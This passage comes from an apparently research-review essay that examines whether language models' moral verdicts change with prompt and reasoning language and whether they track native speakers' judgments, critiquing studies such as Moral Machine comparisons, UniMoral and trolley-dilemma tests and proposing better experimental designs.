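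To test whether the persona was responsible, the researchers dropped it and told three models to answer 30 stories in Chinese while keeping the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen3 and from 12% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of the differences remained. The reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one for each of the others, which is too few to show how much of the effect comes from the persona.

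Models also do not always reason in the language they are told to use. They nearly always reasoned in Chinese about stories in English when told to, but some were less consistent when told to reason in English about stories in Chinese. In that case, six of the nine models complied at least 94% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 complied about 74%. Ernie complied on 37% of the Reddit stories and on none of the Chinese ones.

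In the six compliant models, the reasoning-language effect was 5.17 points and the story-language effect was 3.54, a ratio of 1.46. In the other three, the effects were 10.71 and 3.13 points. Li and colleagues correctly point out that reasoning language had the larger effect in both groups. But the reasoning-language effect was larger in the models that followed the instruction least, which is odd if the language of the reasoning is the cause.

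Ernie condemned the narrators of Chinese stories 43.6% of the time when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If it always reasoned in Chinese, even when told to use English, the 12-point difference must come from something else in the instructions, such as the persona or the language required for the final explanation.

Length is another possible confound. Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning, and shorter reasoning was associated with milder verdicts. But English often needs three or four times as many characters as Chinese for the same content, so character counts may greatly exaggerate any difference in how much the models reasoned. Counting distinct arguments, or comparing the texts' lengths after translation into English, would be a fairer check.

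Translation is less of a problem for the reasoning-language effect than for the prompt-language effect, because the model reads the same dilemma whichever language it reasons in. In Touchent's study, the prompts were translated by Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. This can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, since the prompt was in English both times, but it could affect the comparison between the original English prompt and the Japanese one. Touchent notes that Gemini Pro 3.1, which did no translating, showed the effect too. However, Gemini read the same translations, so a Japanese phrase that made launching sound worse would have reached both models.

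In Touchent's template, the reasoning comes last, after a message, the chosen action and the target. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it followed the template, it named its action before it wrote the visible reasons, and those reasons could not have caused the choice. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs whose reasoning contained moral words, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent sees this as a sign of a different mode of reasoning. The difference is at least as easy to explain if the model was justifying a choice it had already made, because a model that has just declined to launch has more reason to use words like "disproportionate".

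Some of the models may also have reasoned before answering, in text that the provider does not show, and Touchent acknowledges that this reasoning could have been in another language. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling a model which language to reason in, which may differ from the effect of the language in which it reached its decision.

Li and colleagues compared pairs of English and Chinese reasoning about the same story, written before the verdict. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to matter somewhat, but many verdicts changed even when it was fairly similar by this measure. The rate fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, but this is weak evidence, because an explanation usually makes the verdict clear.

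### What happens inside the model

If models do most of their processing in a form that is independent of language, the language they reason in might change how the reasoning is worded but have little effect on the verdict. Several studies have looked for such a form in the activity of the network's layers, which process a text one after another.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens, which takes a model's internal state partway through the layers and applies the step that normally turns the final state into the next word. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the logit lens produced "water", "lake" and "sun" from the middle layers, before the last layers produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words did not appear in English first.

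For Mandarin text, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2, a model trained mainly on English. Schut and colleagues also pushed the models' internal states towards a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in other languages. Directions computed from English sentences worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows that the English-like states influence what the model writes.

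English may simply be the language these models know best. According to *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), earlier work found that Llama 2 relied on English internally, while models trained on both Japanese and English leaned towards Japanese. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on data that was 20% to 90% English, and one model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers used largely the same features for all the languages, while the early and late layers were more language-specific. The model trained without English had the same structure. Anthropic also found features inside Claude that English, French and Chinese share.

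The evidence for a shared space is stronger than the evidence that the space is English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different methods to the same internal states of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the methods often disagreed. The logit lens detected a lot of English. A method that compares each state with the typical states for each language detected much less, and usually gave more weight to the language of the task. Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so there is no correct answer to check either method against.

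Verdicts could still differ between languages even if the model processes those languages in a shared space. Each sentence of the model's reasoning affects what it writes next, so it may continue differently after the Japanese word *dōgi* (roughly, "moral duty") than after the English word "strategy". The late layers, which choose the words of a particular language, could also change the verdict when the decision is close.

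The opposite possibility is that the model settles on its answer before it finishes reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found signs of this in mathematics. Across 11 languages, models often had the correct answer before they wrote out all the steps, though less often in languages with little training text and on harder problems. The internal path to the answer was broadly similar to the one in English. If moral verdicts worked like this, the language of the later reasoning would have little effect, but an instruction given at the start could have a large one. Unlike a mathematics problem, however, a dilemma may not have one correct answer for the model to converge on. None of these studies traced how a model arrives at a moral verdict internally.

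### Moving the reasoning from one language to another

A more direct experiment would separate the content of the reasoning from its language. The researcher would have the model reason in Japanese about an English dilemma, remove any sentence that states the verdict, and translate the rest into English. The model would then receive the dilemma again, with either the Japanese reasoning or its English translation already written at the start of its answer, and give only the verdict. For comparison, the researcher would repeat the procedure with English reasoning translated into Japanese.

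If verdicts depend on the content of the reasoning, the Japanese reasoning should lead to much the same verdicts in either language. Researchers would then need to explain why the model's reasoning includes different considerations in Japanese. If verdicts depend on the language, translating the reasoning should be enough to change them. Neither result would depend on a persona or on whether the model complies with an instruction, although translation could introduce errors. The researcher must be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, which usually requires a model with openly available weights.

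Where that isn't possible, the two-by-two design is still useful with a plainer instruction, such as "Write your reasoning in Japanese". Adding a condition with no instruction about language would have revealed the jump from 40% to 93% as part of the design. The template should ask for the reasoning before the verdict, and the researcher should check which language the model used and report the runs in which it didn't follow the instruction.

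## Comparing a model's verdicts with those of native speakers

Varying the prompt language and the reasoning language separately can show which of them changes a verdict, but not whether the new verdict is closer to what speakers of that language think. If the cultural explanation is right and a model has learned moral differences from its training text, its verdicts should vary between languages in the same way as the speakers' judgments do. Verdicts that are close to the speakers' judgments on average are not enough to show this.

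### Closeness and tracking

Suppose that 80% of the speakers of one language give a permissive verdict on a dilemma, compared with 70% of the speakers of a second language and 60% of the speakers of a third. The table compares them with three invented models:

| | Speakers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 80% | 70% | 60% | 72% |
| Second language | 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
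| Third language | 60% | 70% | 40% | 68% |
| Average distance from speakers | | 6.7 points | 20 points | 5.3 points |
| Change in the model for each 10-point change among speakers | | 0 points | 10 points | 2 points |

Model A is much closer to the speakers than Model B, but it gives the same answer in every language. Model B's verdicts are too strict in every language, yet it reproduces the differences between the groups exactly. Model C is the closest and puts the languages in the right order, so its correlation with the speakers is perfect, but it shrinks the differences between languages to a fifth of their real size. A study of cultural tracking should therefore report the slope (the last row of the table) as well as the correlation.

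A single distance score mixes two kinds of error. If d is the model's figure minus the speakers' figure in each language, then

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right measures how much too strict or too permissive the model is overall, and the second measures how badly it misses the differences between languages. The equation is 400 = 400 + 0 for Model B and 67 = 0 + 67 for Model A, so all of Model A's error comes from the second term.

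Three languages are too few for a test, since a model would put them in the right order by luck one time in six. Using many dilemmas helps, but the resulting correlation can mislead. People almost everywhere condemn some acts more than others, so the verdicts of a model that has learned this general ranking will correlate with those of speakers of any language. Researchers can remove this effect by subtracting each dilemma's average across languages from both the model's and the speakers' figures, then correlating the remainders.

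Researchers can also compare the model's verdicts in each language with the judgments of people who speak a different one, such as its Hindi verdicts with the judgments of Russian speakers. If these mismatched pairs agree as well as the matched ones, the model's verdicts don't reflect how each language's speakers in particular judge the dilemmas. Verdicts should also differ more between languages than between paraphrases in the same language, or there may be no language effect to explain.

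### The multilingual trolley study

Jin and colleagues compared the verdicts of 19 models, released up to 2024, with the results of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgments. In each scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed and it will kill one of two groups. The groups differ in one of six respects: species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 scenarios in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They presented each scenario twice in each language, swapping the order of the two groups, which made 98,440 prompts.

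For each language, they calculated how often a model saved humans instead of pets, the larger group instead of the smaller one, and so on. This gives six shares between 0 and 1, which they compared with the corresponding human shares:

distance = √((p₁ − h₁)² + (p₂ − h₂)² + … + (p₆ − h₆)²)

Here p is the model's share and h the human share. The distance ranges from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). Averaged over languages and weighted by number of speakers, it was lowest for three Llama models (0.55 to 0.57) and highest for GPT-4o mini (1.45). A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on each of the six preferences, so even the best models were not very close to the human shares.

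A low score is also ambiguous. The human figure is the share of people who made a choice, but the model's is the share of scenarios in which it made that choice, because Jin and colleagues turned off the randomness in its answers. If 75% of people chose the same side on each of the six preferences, a model that always agreed with the majority would have shares of 100% and a distance of √(6 × 0.25²), or 0.61. A model that answered at random would have shares of 50% and the same distance.

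Random answers could therefore score about as well as the best models in the study. Llama 3 8B, which had the third-lowest distance, saved the younger group 52% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, always saved humans over pets, and Jin and colleagues attribute much of its distance to such all-or-nothing preferences.

Every model's answers varied with the language, with standard deviations across languages ranging from 14.7 to 24.7, apparently in percentage points. (The paper's text describes this as variation in the distance from human answers, but the formula uses the preferences themselves.) Some of the variation across languages must come from wording. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the opening of the scenarios in 14 languages, two Llama 3 models gave the same answer to a pair of paraphrases only 81% of the time.

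A more serious problem for the cultural explanation is that languages with similar answers don't always come from similar cultures. For each of three models, Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four clusters by the similarity of the model's answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, Dutch was in a cluster with Hmong, Hawaiian and Yoruba, while German was with Bengali, Persian and Samoan. Czech and Slovak were in different clusters, as were Serbian and Croatian. GPT-4's smallest cluster was Cebuano, Spanish, Latin and Tajik.

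GPT-3's verdicts may still track those of native speakers even though its answers group some languages oddly, because people's preferences may not follow language families either. But at least some of the clustering looks like noise. The list of languages includes Hebrew twice, under an old and a new code, and GPT-3's two sets of Hebrew answers fell into different clusters. The cause was either a slight difference between two translations or some instability in the model.

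Jin and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were further from people's in less widely spoken languages. For all 19 models, the correlation between this distance and a language's number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09. Llama 3.1 70B's distance was 0.58 in English and 0.51 in Hindi, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues see these results as evidence against a bias towards major languages.

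That conclusion is too strong, partly because the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much training text a language has. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but far less text online than German. More importantly, if a model's weak command of a language makes its answers more random, the distance need not increase. The study shows that these models' preferences vary with the language, but neither the distances nor the clusters show that this variation follows the differences between human speakers.

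### Matching languages to populations

The Moral Machine results are grouped by country, whereas a model answers in a language. Matching the two is fairly easy for Italian, which is mostly spoken in Italy, but much harder for English, French, Spanish or Arabic. Jin and colleagues match English to the United States, Jamaica and Rwanda, and French to France, Benin and Burkina Faso, although few people in Rwanda speak English as their first language and few in Burkina Faso speak French as theirs. For countries with several languages, they suggest an average weighted by the number of native speakers, and they acknowledge that this is only approximate.

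A model asked in Spanish, with no country mentioned, gives one set of answers. If people in Spain and Mexico disagree, those answers can't match both, even if the figures for each population are perfect. Some of the model's apparent failure to track native speakers' verdicts would then come from the experiment, because the prompt left out information the model might have used.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, use a better matching method. They compare GPT-4o mini's answers with those in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people in many countries how justifiable certain acts are. The surveys record the language of each interview, so the researchers could weight the model's answers by language. For Switzerland, they combined 70% of the model's German score with 25% of its French score and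 5% of its Italian score.

This ties the comparison to the languages that respondents used, but countries that share a language remain a problem. In 12 Latin American countries and territories, all the interviews were in Spanish. The method therefore gives the model identical scores for Mexico and Uruguay, whatever it may have learned about either country.

Researchers could avoid this problem by using the same surveys to compare languages within one country. In Kazakhstan, 53% of the interviews were in Kazakh and 47% in Russian, and in Ukraine, 54% were in Ukrainian and 46% in Russian. Researchers could test whether a model's Kazakh and Russian answers differ in the same way as those of the two groups of respondents. Both groups live under the same laws and institutions, though they may also differ in age, education or where they live.

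Another solution is to collect judgments by language from the start, which removes the need to convert countries into languages. UniMoral, the native dataset used by Farid and colleagues, does this for six languages. Someone still has to decide whose judgments represent Spanish speakers, but at least readers can see that choice in the data.

### Agreement with native judgments

Farid and colleagues tested their 13 open models on 194 UniMoral items per language, in which people choose between actions, and treated the choice of the majority as the correct answer. The models' scores were:

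| Language | F1 against native judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

F1 combines two measures of agreement. Take the items on which a model chooses action A. Precision is the share of these on which most speakers also chose A. Recall is the share of all the items on which most speakers chose A that the model also answered with A. Then

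F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted version used here averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, giving more weight to answers the majority chose more often.

Suppose there are two actions, and speakers prefer each of them on half of the items. Several quite different models would then get these scores:

| Behaviour of the model | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the speakers on 70% of items | 0.70 |
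| Answers at random | 0.50 |
| Always chooses the same action | 0.33 |
| Gives a readable answer on only 25% of items, and agrees with the speakers on 80% of those | 0.32 |

The last row assumes that unreadable answers count as errors. Under these assumptions, the Hindi score of 0.32 is well below what random answers would achieve. Moral disagreement alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because a model giving varied, readable answers would have to disagree with the Hindi-speaking majority on about two thirds of the items to score this low. It seems more likely that the model had a fixed preference for one option or gave many unusable answers.

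Some other evidence in the paper supports this reading. When Farid and colleagues compared one model's answers to the story about the overworked trainer, their program could not read a verdict in the answer to the Hindi prompt. The best of the 13 models, Qwen3.5-27B, also wrote shorter explanations in Hindi, and only 47% of them clearly stated a decision, compared with 68% in English and 70% in Spanish.

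### English-centred values, weak command or different items

Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the judgments can explain the advantage of English, since that advantage persists in UniMoral. At least three explanations remain. The models may apply the values of English speakers in every language, they may have a weak command of some languages, or the six sets of items may differ in difficulty.

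If the models applied English speakers' values in every language, their agreement with Hindi speakers would depend on how often the two groups of people agree. Researchers could measure this by asking Hindi and English speakers about the same items. If the groups agreed on 80% of them, a model that matches English speakers 75% of the time and gives the same verdicts in Hindi would match Hindi speakers on about 65% (assuming that its errors are unrelated to where the groups disagree). A Hindi score of 32% would require the two groups to disagree about most dilemmas. English-centred values could plausibly explain much of the difference between English and Spanish or Russian, but probably not the Hindi score.

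Weak command of the language is the better explanation for Hindi. GPT-4 also did much worse in Hindi when Agarwal and colleagues gave it an explicit moral policy, so that it didn't need to know what Hindi speakers think. The Qwen3.5 models provide some further support, because the larger ones generally did better, with especially large gains in Arabic and Hindi. Larger models may understand these languages better, although they may also know more about their speakers.

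The Gemma 4 models complicate this explanation, because the 26-billion-parameter version did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some of the smaller ones. A developer's list of supported languages is also a poor guide to performance. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are both listed as supporting all six languages, yet Farid and colleagues found large differences between them.

Differences between the scenarios are the hardest explanation to assess. If UniMoral's scenarios are native to each language, the Hindi and English sets contain different ones, and the Hindi scenarios might be more controversial. If speakers split 55 to 45 on a scenario, even someone who knows them well will often fail to predict the majority. To allow for this, researchers could calculate how well a single speaker's answers match the majority of the others. If the average Hindi speaker scored only 0.60 by this measure, a model that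 scored 0.55 would be doing nearly as well as a person.

The number of items matters less. With 194 items, a score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The scores for Spanish, Chinese and Russian are too close to separate clearly, but chance does not explain the difference between English and Hindi.

To separate a model's weak command of a language from its values, researchers can ask it a few questions about each story, such as who would be harmed and what the person is considering. If the model gets these wrong, its verdict is poor evidence about its values. Researchers can also describe a Hindi story in English and ask the model which action most Hindi speakers would choose. If it predicts their choices well in English but its own verdicts in Hindi match theirs poorly, it has learned something about their judgments that it does not use when answering in Hindi. If its predictions in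 English are also poor, that suggests it lacks the cultural knowledge.

### The Chinese benchmark

Farid and colleagues also used CMoralEval, a benchmark that Chinese researchers wrote and labelled in Chinese, and translated its items into the other five languages. Models scored highest against the Chinese labels in Russian, at 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish. If a Chinese prompt led models to apply Chinese moral standards, the score should have been highest in Chinese. The paper's abstract and introduction describe English as leading, which is true only in comparison with Chinese.

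The scores are too low for this result to be strong evidence against a cultural effect. The researchers turned each multiple-choice item into a yes-or-no question by pairing the situation with either the correct or an incorrect action. If the two kinds of pair were about equally common, random answers would score about 0.50. In that case, the models were barely better than chance in their best language, and small differences between languages are weak evidence of whose values they follow. On the benchmarks written in English, by contrast, the English scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

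### Local text and similar reasoning

The training text behind OLMo 2's answers and the reasoning in Qwen3.5-27B's explanations are both evidence about whether models have absorbed local values. OLMo 2's answers mostly matched training text in the same language, but the verdicts of the models in the study agreed poorly with those of native speakers in some of those languages.

It is also uncertain what the tracing measured. For Chinese answers, an unusually large share of the matches came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code, which is an unlikely source of Chinese moral views. Some matches may only reflect set phrases or the required answer format. For Arabic and Hindi answers, most of the ten web pages that matched most often were in English. Correct and incorrect English answers overlapped with the training text almost equally, so greater overlap did not go with better agreement.

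To compare the reasoning, Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score Qwen's explanations for ten ethical frameworks, such as concern for outcomes, duties and care for particular people. Outcomes had the largest share of the total in five languages, at 38% to 56%, and duties had the largest share in Hindi, at 38%. Appeals to divine commands received at most 3% in any language, including Arabic.

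The similarity may come partly from the prompts, many of which specified the framework the model should use. One Hindi prompt, for instance, cast the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. When the instructions name the same frameworks in six languages, we should expect the explanations to mention them too. Asking only for a verdict and a reason would be a fairer test.

Farid and colleagues note that the emphasis on duty in Hindi is broadly consistent with research on South Asian morality. But the models agreed least with native speakers in Hindi. If the explanations reflected Hindi speakers' values, we would expect the verdicts to reflect them too. The scoring was also less accurate in Hindi. When an expert checked 20 explanations in each language, the average error was twice as large in Hindi as in English.

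UniMoral also includes questionnaire data on the moral values of the people who judged its dilemmas. Farid and colleagues tested whether these values predicted the models' choices. Concern about care was not significantly associated with the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the measured values were. With fewer than 200 items per language, the study could easily have missed a modest association, so these results are only weak evidence that the models' choices don't track people's values.

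### Population surveys

Vicario and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they compare differences between countries in the surveys with those in a model's answers. Their 13 questions ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or prostitution can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times in every survey language and averaged the answers.

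The model's answers correlated best with those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries, as one would expect if it had learned Western values. But this does not show that changing the language made the answers more Western. Each country's correlation was calculated across the 13 questions, so a model that gave the same typically Western answers in every language would also correlate best with Western countries.

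The differences between countries are more informative. For each pair of countries, Vicario and colleagues calculated how much the survey answers differed and how much the model's answers for those countries differed. They divided the countries into WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD groups. Differences between the two groups were generally smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. Differences within each group tended to be slightly larger in the model's answers, except between countries with the same language.

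Model C in the first table makes the same kind of error, since it shrinks real differences. Larger distances within a group don't show better tracking either, because random variation between languages would also increase them. The results differed considerably by topic:

- **Breaking civic rules.** On bribery, tax cheating, benefit fraud and fare dodging, the model condemned the acts almost completely in every language. It was stricter than most populations and showed very little of the variation between them.
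- **Personal and bioethical questions.** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around those of Western countries. This topic accounts for most of the lost distance between the two groups.
- **Public and social order.** On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, the model was more accepting than people outside the Western group. For Western countries, it was sometimes more accepting and sometimes less.
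- **Political violence.** People in nearly all countries rejected it, but the model was more accepting and its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

The paper contradicts itself about the personal questions. One passage describes the model as stricter than non-Western populations, but another describes Western populations as more accepting and the model as moving towards their views. The second description fits the other results and the paper's definition of the differences, so the model was probably more permissive than people in non-Western countries.

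The model's verdicts on political violence disagreed with people's because the model's varied with language and people's hardly did. This result rests on a single question, and Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depend on how it interprets the term "political violence". A translation that suggests street protests will get a different answer from one that suggests assassinations. The results on other topics depend less on one phrase, but all the findings concern a single small model from 2024.

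### Moral questionnaires

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a questionnaire with 36 statements about moral values, six each for care, equality, proportional reward, loyalty, authority and purity. On a five-point scale, the models rated how well each statement described them. Aksoy ran the questionnaire 100 times per model in each of eight languages, using existing official translations. For six of the languages, Aksoy compared the results with those of 100 people who had answered the same questionnaire.

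The models' verdicts were generally closer to people's in English than in Arabic or Japanese. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini matched people more closely than the smaller Llama and Mistral models did. All the models gave different answers in different languages, which Aksoy takes as a sign that they adapt to cultural contexts and don't simply impose English norms.

A model's verdicts can vary between languages without varying in the same direction as native speakers' verdicts. One group of statements, on equality, includes the idea that the world would be better if everyone earned the same. In the published averages for this group, GPT-4o mini scored higher in Arabic (3.46) than in any of the other seven languages, while Llama 3.1 8B scored lower in Arabic (1.33) than in any other. These results can't both match how Arabic speakers compare with speakers of the other languages.

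GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama don't agree about which languages score high on equality. The correlations between their scores across the eight languages, calculated from Aksoy's averages, are between −0.27 and 0.11. If the differences between languages came from culture, models trained on broadly similar text should agree more than this. On loyalty the correlations are 0.56 to 0.70. The models may have learned a real cultural difference in loyalty, but the agreement could also come from the wording of the translated statements, which was the same for all three. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to check whether speakers' own loyalty scores put the languages in the same order.

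So far, models have often been closest to people in English and in Western countries, and their answers vary between languages without clearly following differences between the speakers. Models usually answer questions of local interest better in the local language, which is the best evidence of local learning, but it concerns facts rather than verdicts. Claude Sonnet is more reluctant to launch a nuclear strike in Japanese, which seems culturally fitting, but we can't tell whether this matches a difference between speakers until Japanese and English speakers have judged the same scenario.

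## Testing whether models show the human effect

A model's verdict can change with the language even when the translations are sound and the new verdict is no closer to that of native speakers. In that case, the model may be showing something like the foreign-language effect. To test this, researchers have to decide which of the model's languages corresponds to a person's second language, and there are at least three candidates.

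### What could count as a model's second language

One candidate for a model's foreign language is a language with little training text. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares English to a person's first language, and languages such as Hindi and Swahili to a third or fourth. It suggests that a model may translate a Swahili question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. Meta's open model Llama 2 sometimes skipped the last step and replied in English to prompts in Swahili and even Chinese. But a model that translated well would reach the same verdicts in Swahili as in English, so on this account any difference would come from translation errors rather than a foreign-language effect.

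Another candidate is a language missing from the preference data. If people recall prohibitions less readily outside the language in which they learned them, the closest match for a model may be a language it reads well but in which it never learned what to refuse or condemn. This is hard to test because developers rarely publish which languages their preference data covers, and because habits learned in English carry over to other languages to some extent.

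The broadest possible definition of a foreign language for a model is any language other than its dominant one. This fits the Italian studies, in which people were more permissive in a regional language they had spoken since childhood. It is also the easiest definition to apply, but it groups German, which many models process almost as well as English, with Swahili.

The definitions can conflict. If a model was trained mostly on English text but its developer collected the preference data in Chinese, its second language is Chinese when defined by the amount of text and English when defined by the preference data.

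None of these definitions matches a bilingual person exactly. Most people in these experiments learned one language at home and another years later in a classroom, whereas a model usually learns its languages together, from a mixture of documents. Training a model on English and adding Chinese afterwards would copy only the order of learning. The safest approach is to choose languages for which the definitions give different answers and see which definition predicts the verdicts.

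### Looking for the human pattern in a model

The best-supported sign of the human effect is a rise in permissive verdicts on the footbridge dilemma with little change on the switch dilemma. A model can show this pattern only if its rate of permissive footbridge verdicts is far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall. GPT-4o's rate is not, but fuller wording can move other models' rates away from the extremes. When Himmelreich described the scene in full, permissive footbridge verdicts rose from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers should choose a wording that does this in the dominant language before they look at results in any other language.

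Process dissociation can show whether the model gives less weight to the rule against harm (a lower D) without giving more weight to outcomes (a higher U). However, models' verdicts are often more extreme than people's, which can make D impossible to calculate. If a model always accepts harm that saves more people and always rejects harm that achieves little, then R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so U = 1 and D = 0/0. So the stories have to be hard enough for the verdicts to vary.

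Refusals can also distort the scores. Suppose a model rejects pointless harm 88% of the time and beneficial harm 48% of the time in English, which gives a D of 0.80 and a U of 0.40. In Hindi it refuses to answer a fifth of the prompts but otherwise gives the same verdicts. If the researcher counts refusals as rejections, the two rates become 90% and 58%, D rises to 0.86 and U falls to 0.32. The model would seem more resistant to harm in Hindi, and the refusals could hide a small human-like effect.

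The remaining mark is a reversal when the dominant language is reversed. Let F(m, l) be the share of permissive verdicts that model m gives on footbridge-type cases in language l. For a mainly English model E and a mainly Chinese model C, two averages separate the possibilities:

second-language effect = ½ × ( [F(E, Chinese) − F(E, English)] + [F(C, English) − F(C, Chinese)] )

effect of Chinese = ½ × ( [F(E, Chinese) − F(E, English)] + [F(C, Chinese) − F(C, English)] )

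Here are two invented pairs of models:

| | E in English | E in Chinese | C in English | C in Chinese | Second-language effect | Effect of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 30% | 42% | 40% | 32% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Pair 2 | 30% | 42% | 28% | 38% | 1 point | 11 points |

The mainly English model behaves the same way in both pairs, so researchers testing only that model could not tell whether an effect was human-like or came from something specific to Chinese, such as a translated phrase or a cultural difference.

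### Early tests with other dilemmas

Agarwal and colleagues asked in 2024 whether models show a foreign-language effect, but none of their four dilemmas is sacrificial. In one, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs. In another, Rajesh can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood if he hides that he eats meat. They gave each dilemma to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in seven languages, 30 times per language.

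The Rajesh case produced the clearest split between English and other languages. GPT-4 answered "should" in English, apparently meaning that Rajesh should take the house, and "shouldn't" in most of the other languages. If a second language weakened the rule against deceiving people, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Agarwal and colleagues then added explicit moral policies and measured two kinds of error. They define bias as the share of cases in which a model kept its default verdict although the policy required the opposite, and confusion as the share in which it abandoned its default although the policy supported it. A model with a firm moral leaning in Hindi should show a lot of bias and little confusion, while one that fails to follow the text should show a lot of both. GPT-4 scored lowest on both measures and Llama 2 showed the most confusion, but the researchers could not determine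 whether the differences between languages came from culture or poor performance.

GPT-4 followed the most abstract policies about outcomes better in Arabic, Russian and Spanish than in English, and it followed those about duties better in Russian and Spanish. Switching from English therefore did not weaken its adherence to duties in particular. This is only weak evidence about the human effect, because following a stated duty is a different task from applying an unstated one.

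Khandelwal and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, a psychological questionnaire in which the model judges a dilemma and then picks the four most important of 12 considerations. Its top choice earns 40 points if it appeals to a general principle instead of self-interest or convention, and the next three choices can earn 30, 20 and 10. ChatGPT averaged 48 points in English, 45 in Chinese, 42 in Russian and 26 in Hindi, where it did no better than picking considerations at random.

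The Russian results are more informative than the Hindi ones. GPT-4 and Llama 2 also reasoned well in Russian, but their Russian verdicts differed from their English ones more than their verdicts in other languages did. Weak command of Russian probably does not explain this. A general second-language effect does not fit well either, because it should also have changed the Spanish verdicts, which stayed close to the English ones. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the models learned Russian values, which differ greatly from those of English-speaking countries in surveys. But Russia is close to China in the same surveys, and the models' Russian and Chinese verdicts differed considerably.

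### Switch, loop and footbridge in six languages

*Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, a 2025 symposium paper by Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues, used cases much closer to those in the human experiments. The researchers gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the switch dilemma, the footbridge dilemma and a "loop" version, in which the side track leads back to the five people and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Native speakers translated the prompts into five other languages.

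Each prompt also told the model to adopt the identity of someone of a particular age, gender and nationality, "with all the typical stereotypes". Each nationality apparently appeared only in its own language, so going from English to French also meant going from an American character to a French one. The study reports how far each model's rate of permissive verdicts differed from that of human respondents. Adding the human rates back gives these figures:

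| Nationality and language | Llama, switch | Llama, footbridge | Mistral, switch | Mistral, footbridge | Qwen, switch | Qwen, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, English | 93% | 59% | 95% | 61% | 80% | 27% |
| Brazilian, Portuguese | 97% | 50% | 91% | 91% | 21% | 28% |
| French, French | 100% | 81% | 64% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| German, German | 68% | 48% | 83% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
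| Russian, Russian | 92% | 57% | 98% | 74% | 69% | 47% |
| Spanish, Spanish | 85% | 35% | 80% | 78% | 31% | 27% |

Mistral looks human-like in Portuguese and Russian, where it accepted pushing much more often than in English and its switch verdicts hardly changed. But in French it accepted pushing about half as often as in English. Across the 15 comparisons with English, the rate of accepting pushing rose by more than 5 points in seven, fell by more than 5 points in five and barely changed in three. If all three models treated every language other than English as a second language, nearly all the changes should have been increases.

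Some of the Qwen figures are hard to explain as moral judgments. With Brazilian characters, Qwen accepted the sacrifice 84% of the time in the loop version, where the victim's body is needed to stop the trolley, but only 21% of the time in the ordinary switch version. Few people would accept the sacrifice in the loop version but reject it in the switch version. The gap more likely comes from the wording of the Portuguese switch prompt or from how another language model classified the answers.

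Hatemo and colleagues print an English and a French example of the switch prompt, but the French text describes the footbridge dilemma. This may be just an editing mistake, but if the models received that text in the switch condition, the French switch figures don't show how they judge the switch dilemma in French.

The researchers could have separated language from nationality by pairing the French text with an American character and the English text with a French one. The simplest test would leave out the characters.

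### ChatGPT, Claude and 1,675 bilinguals

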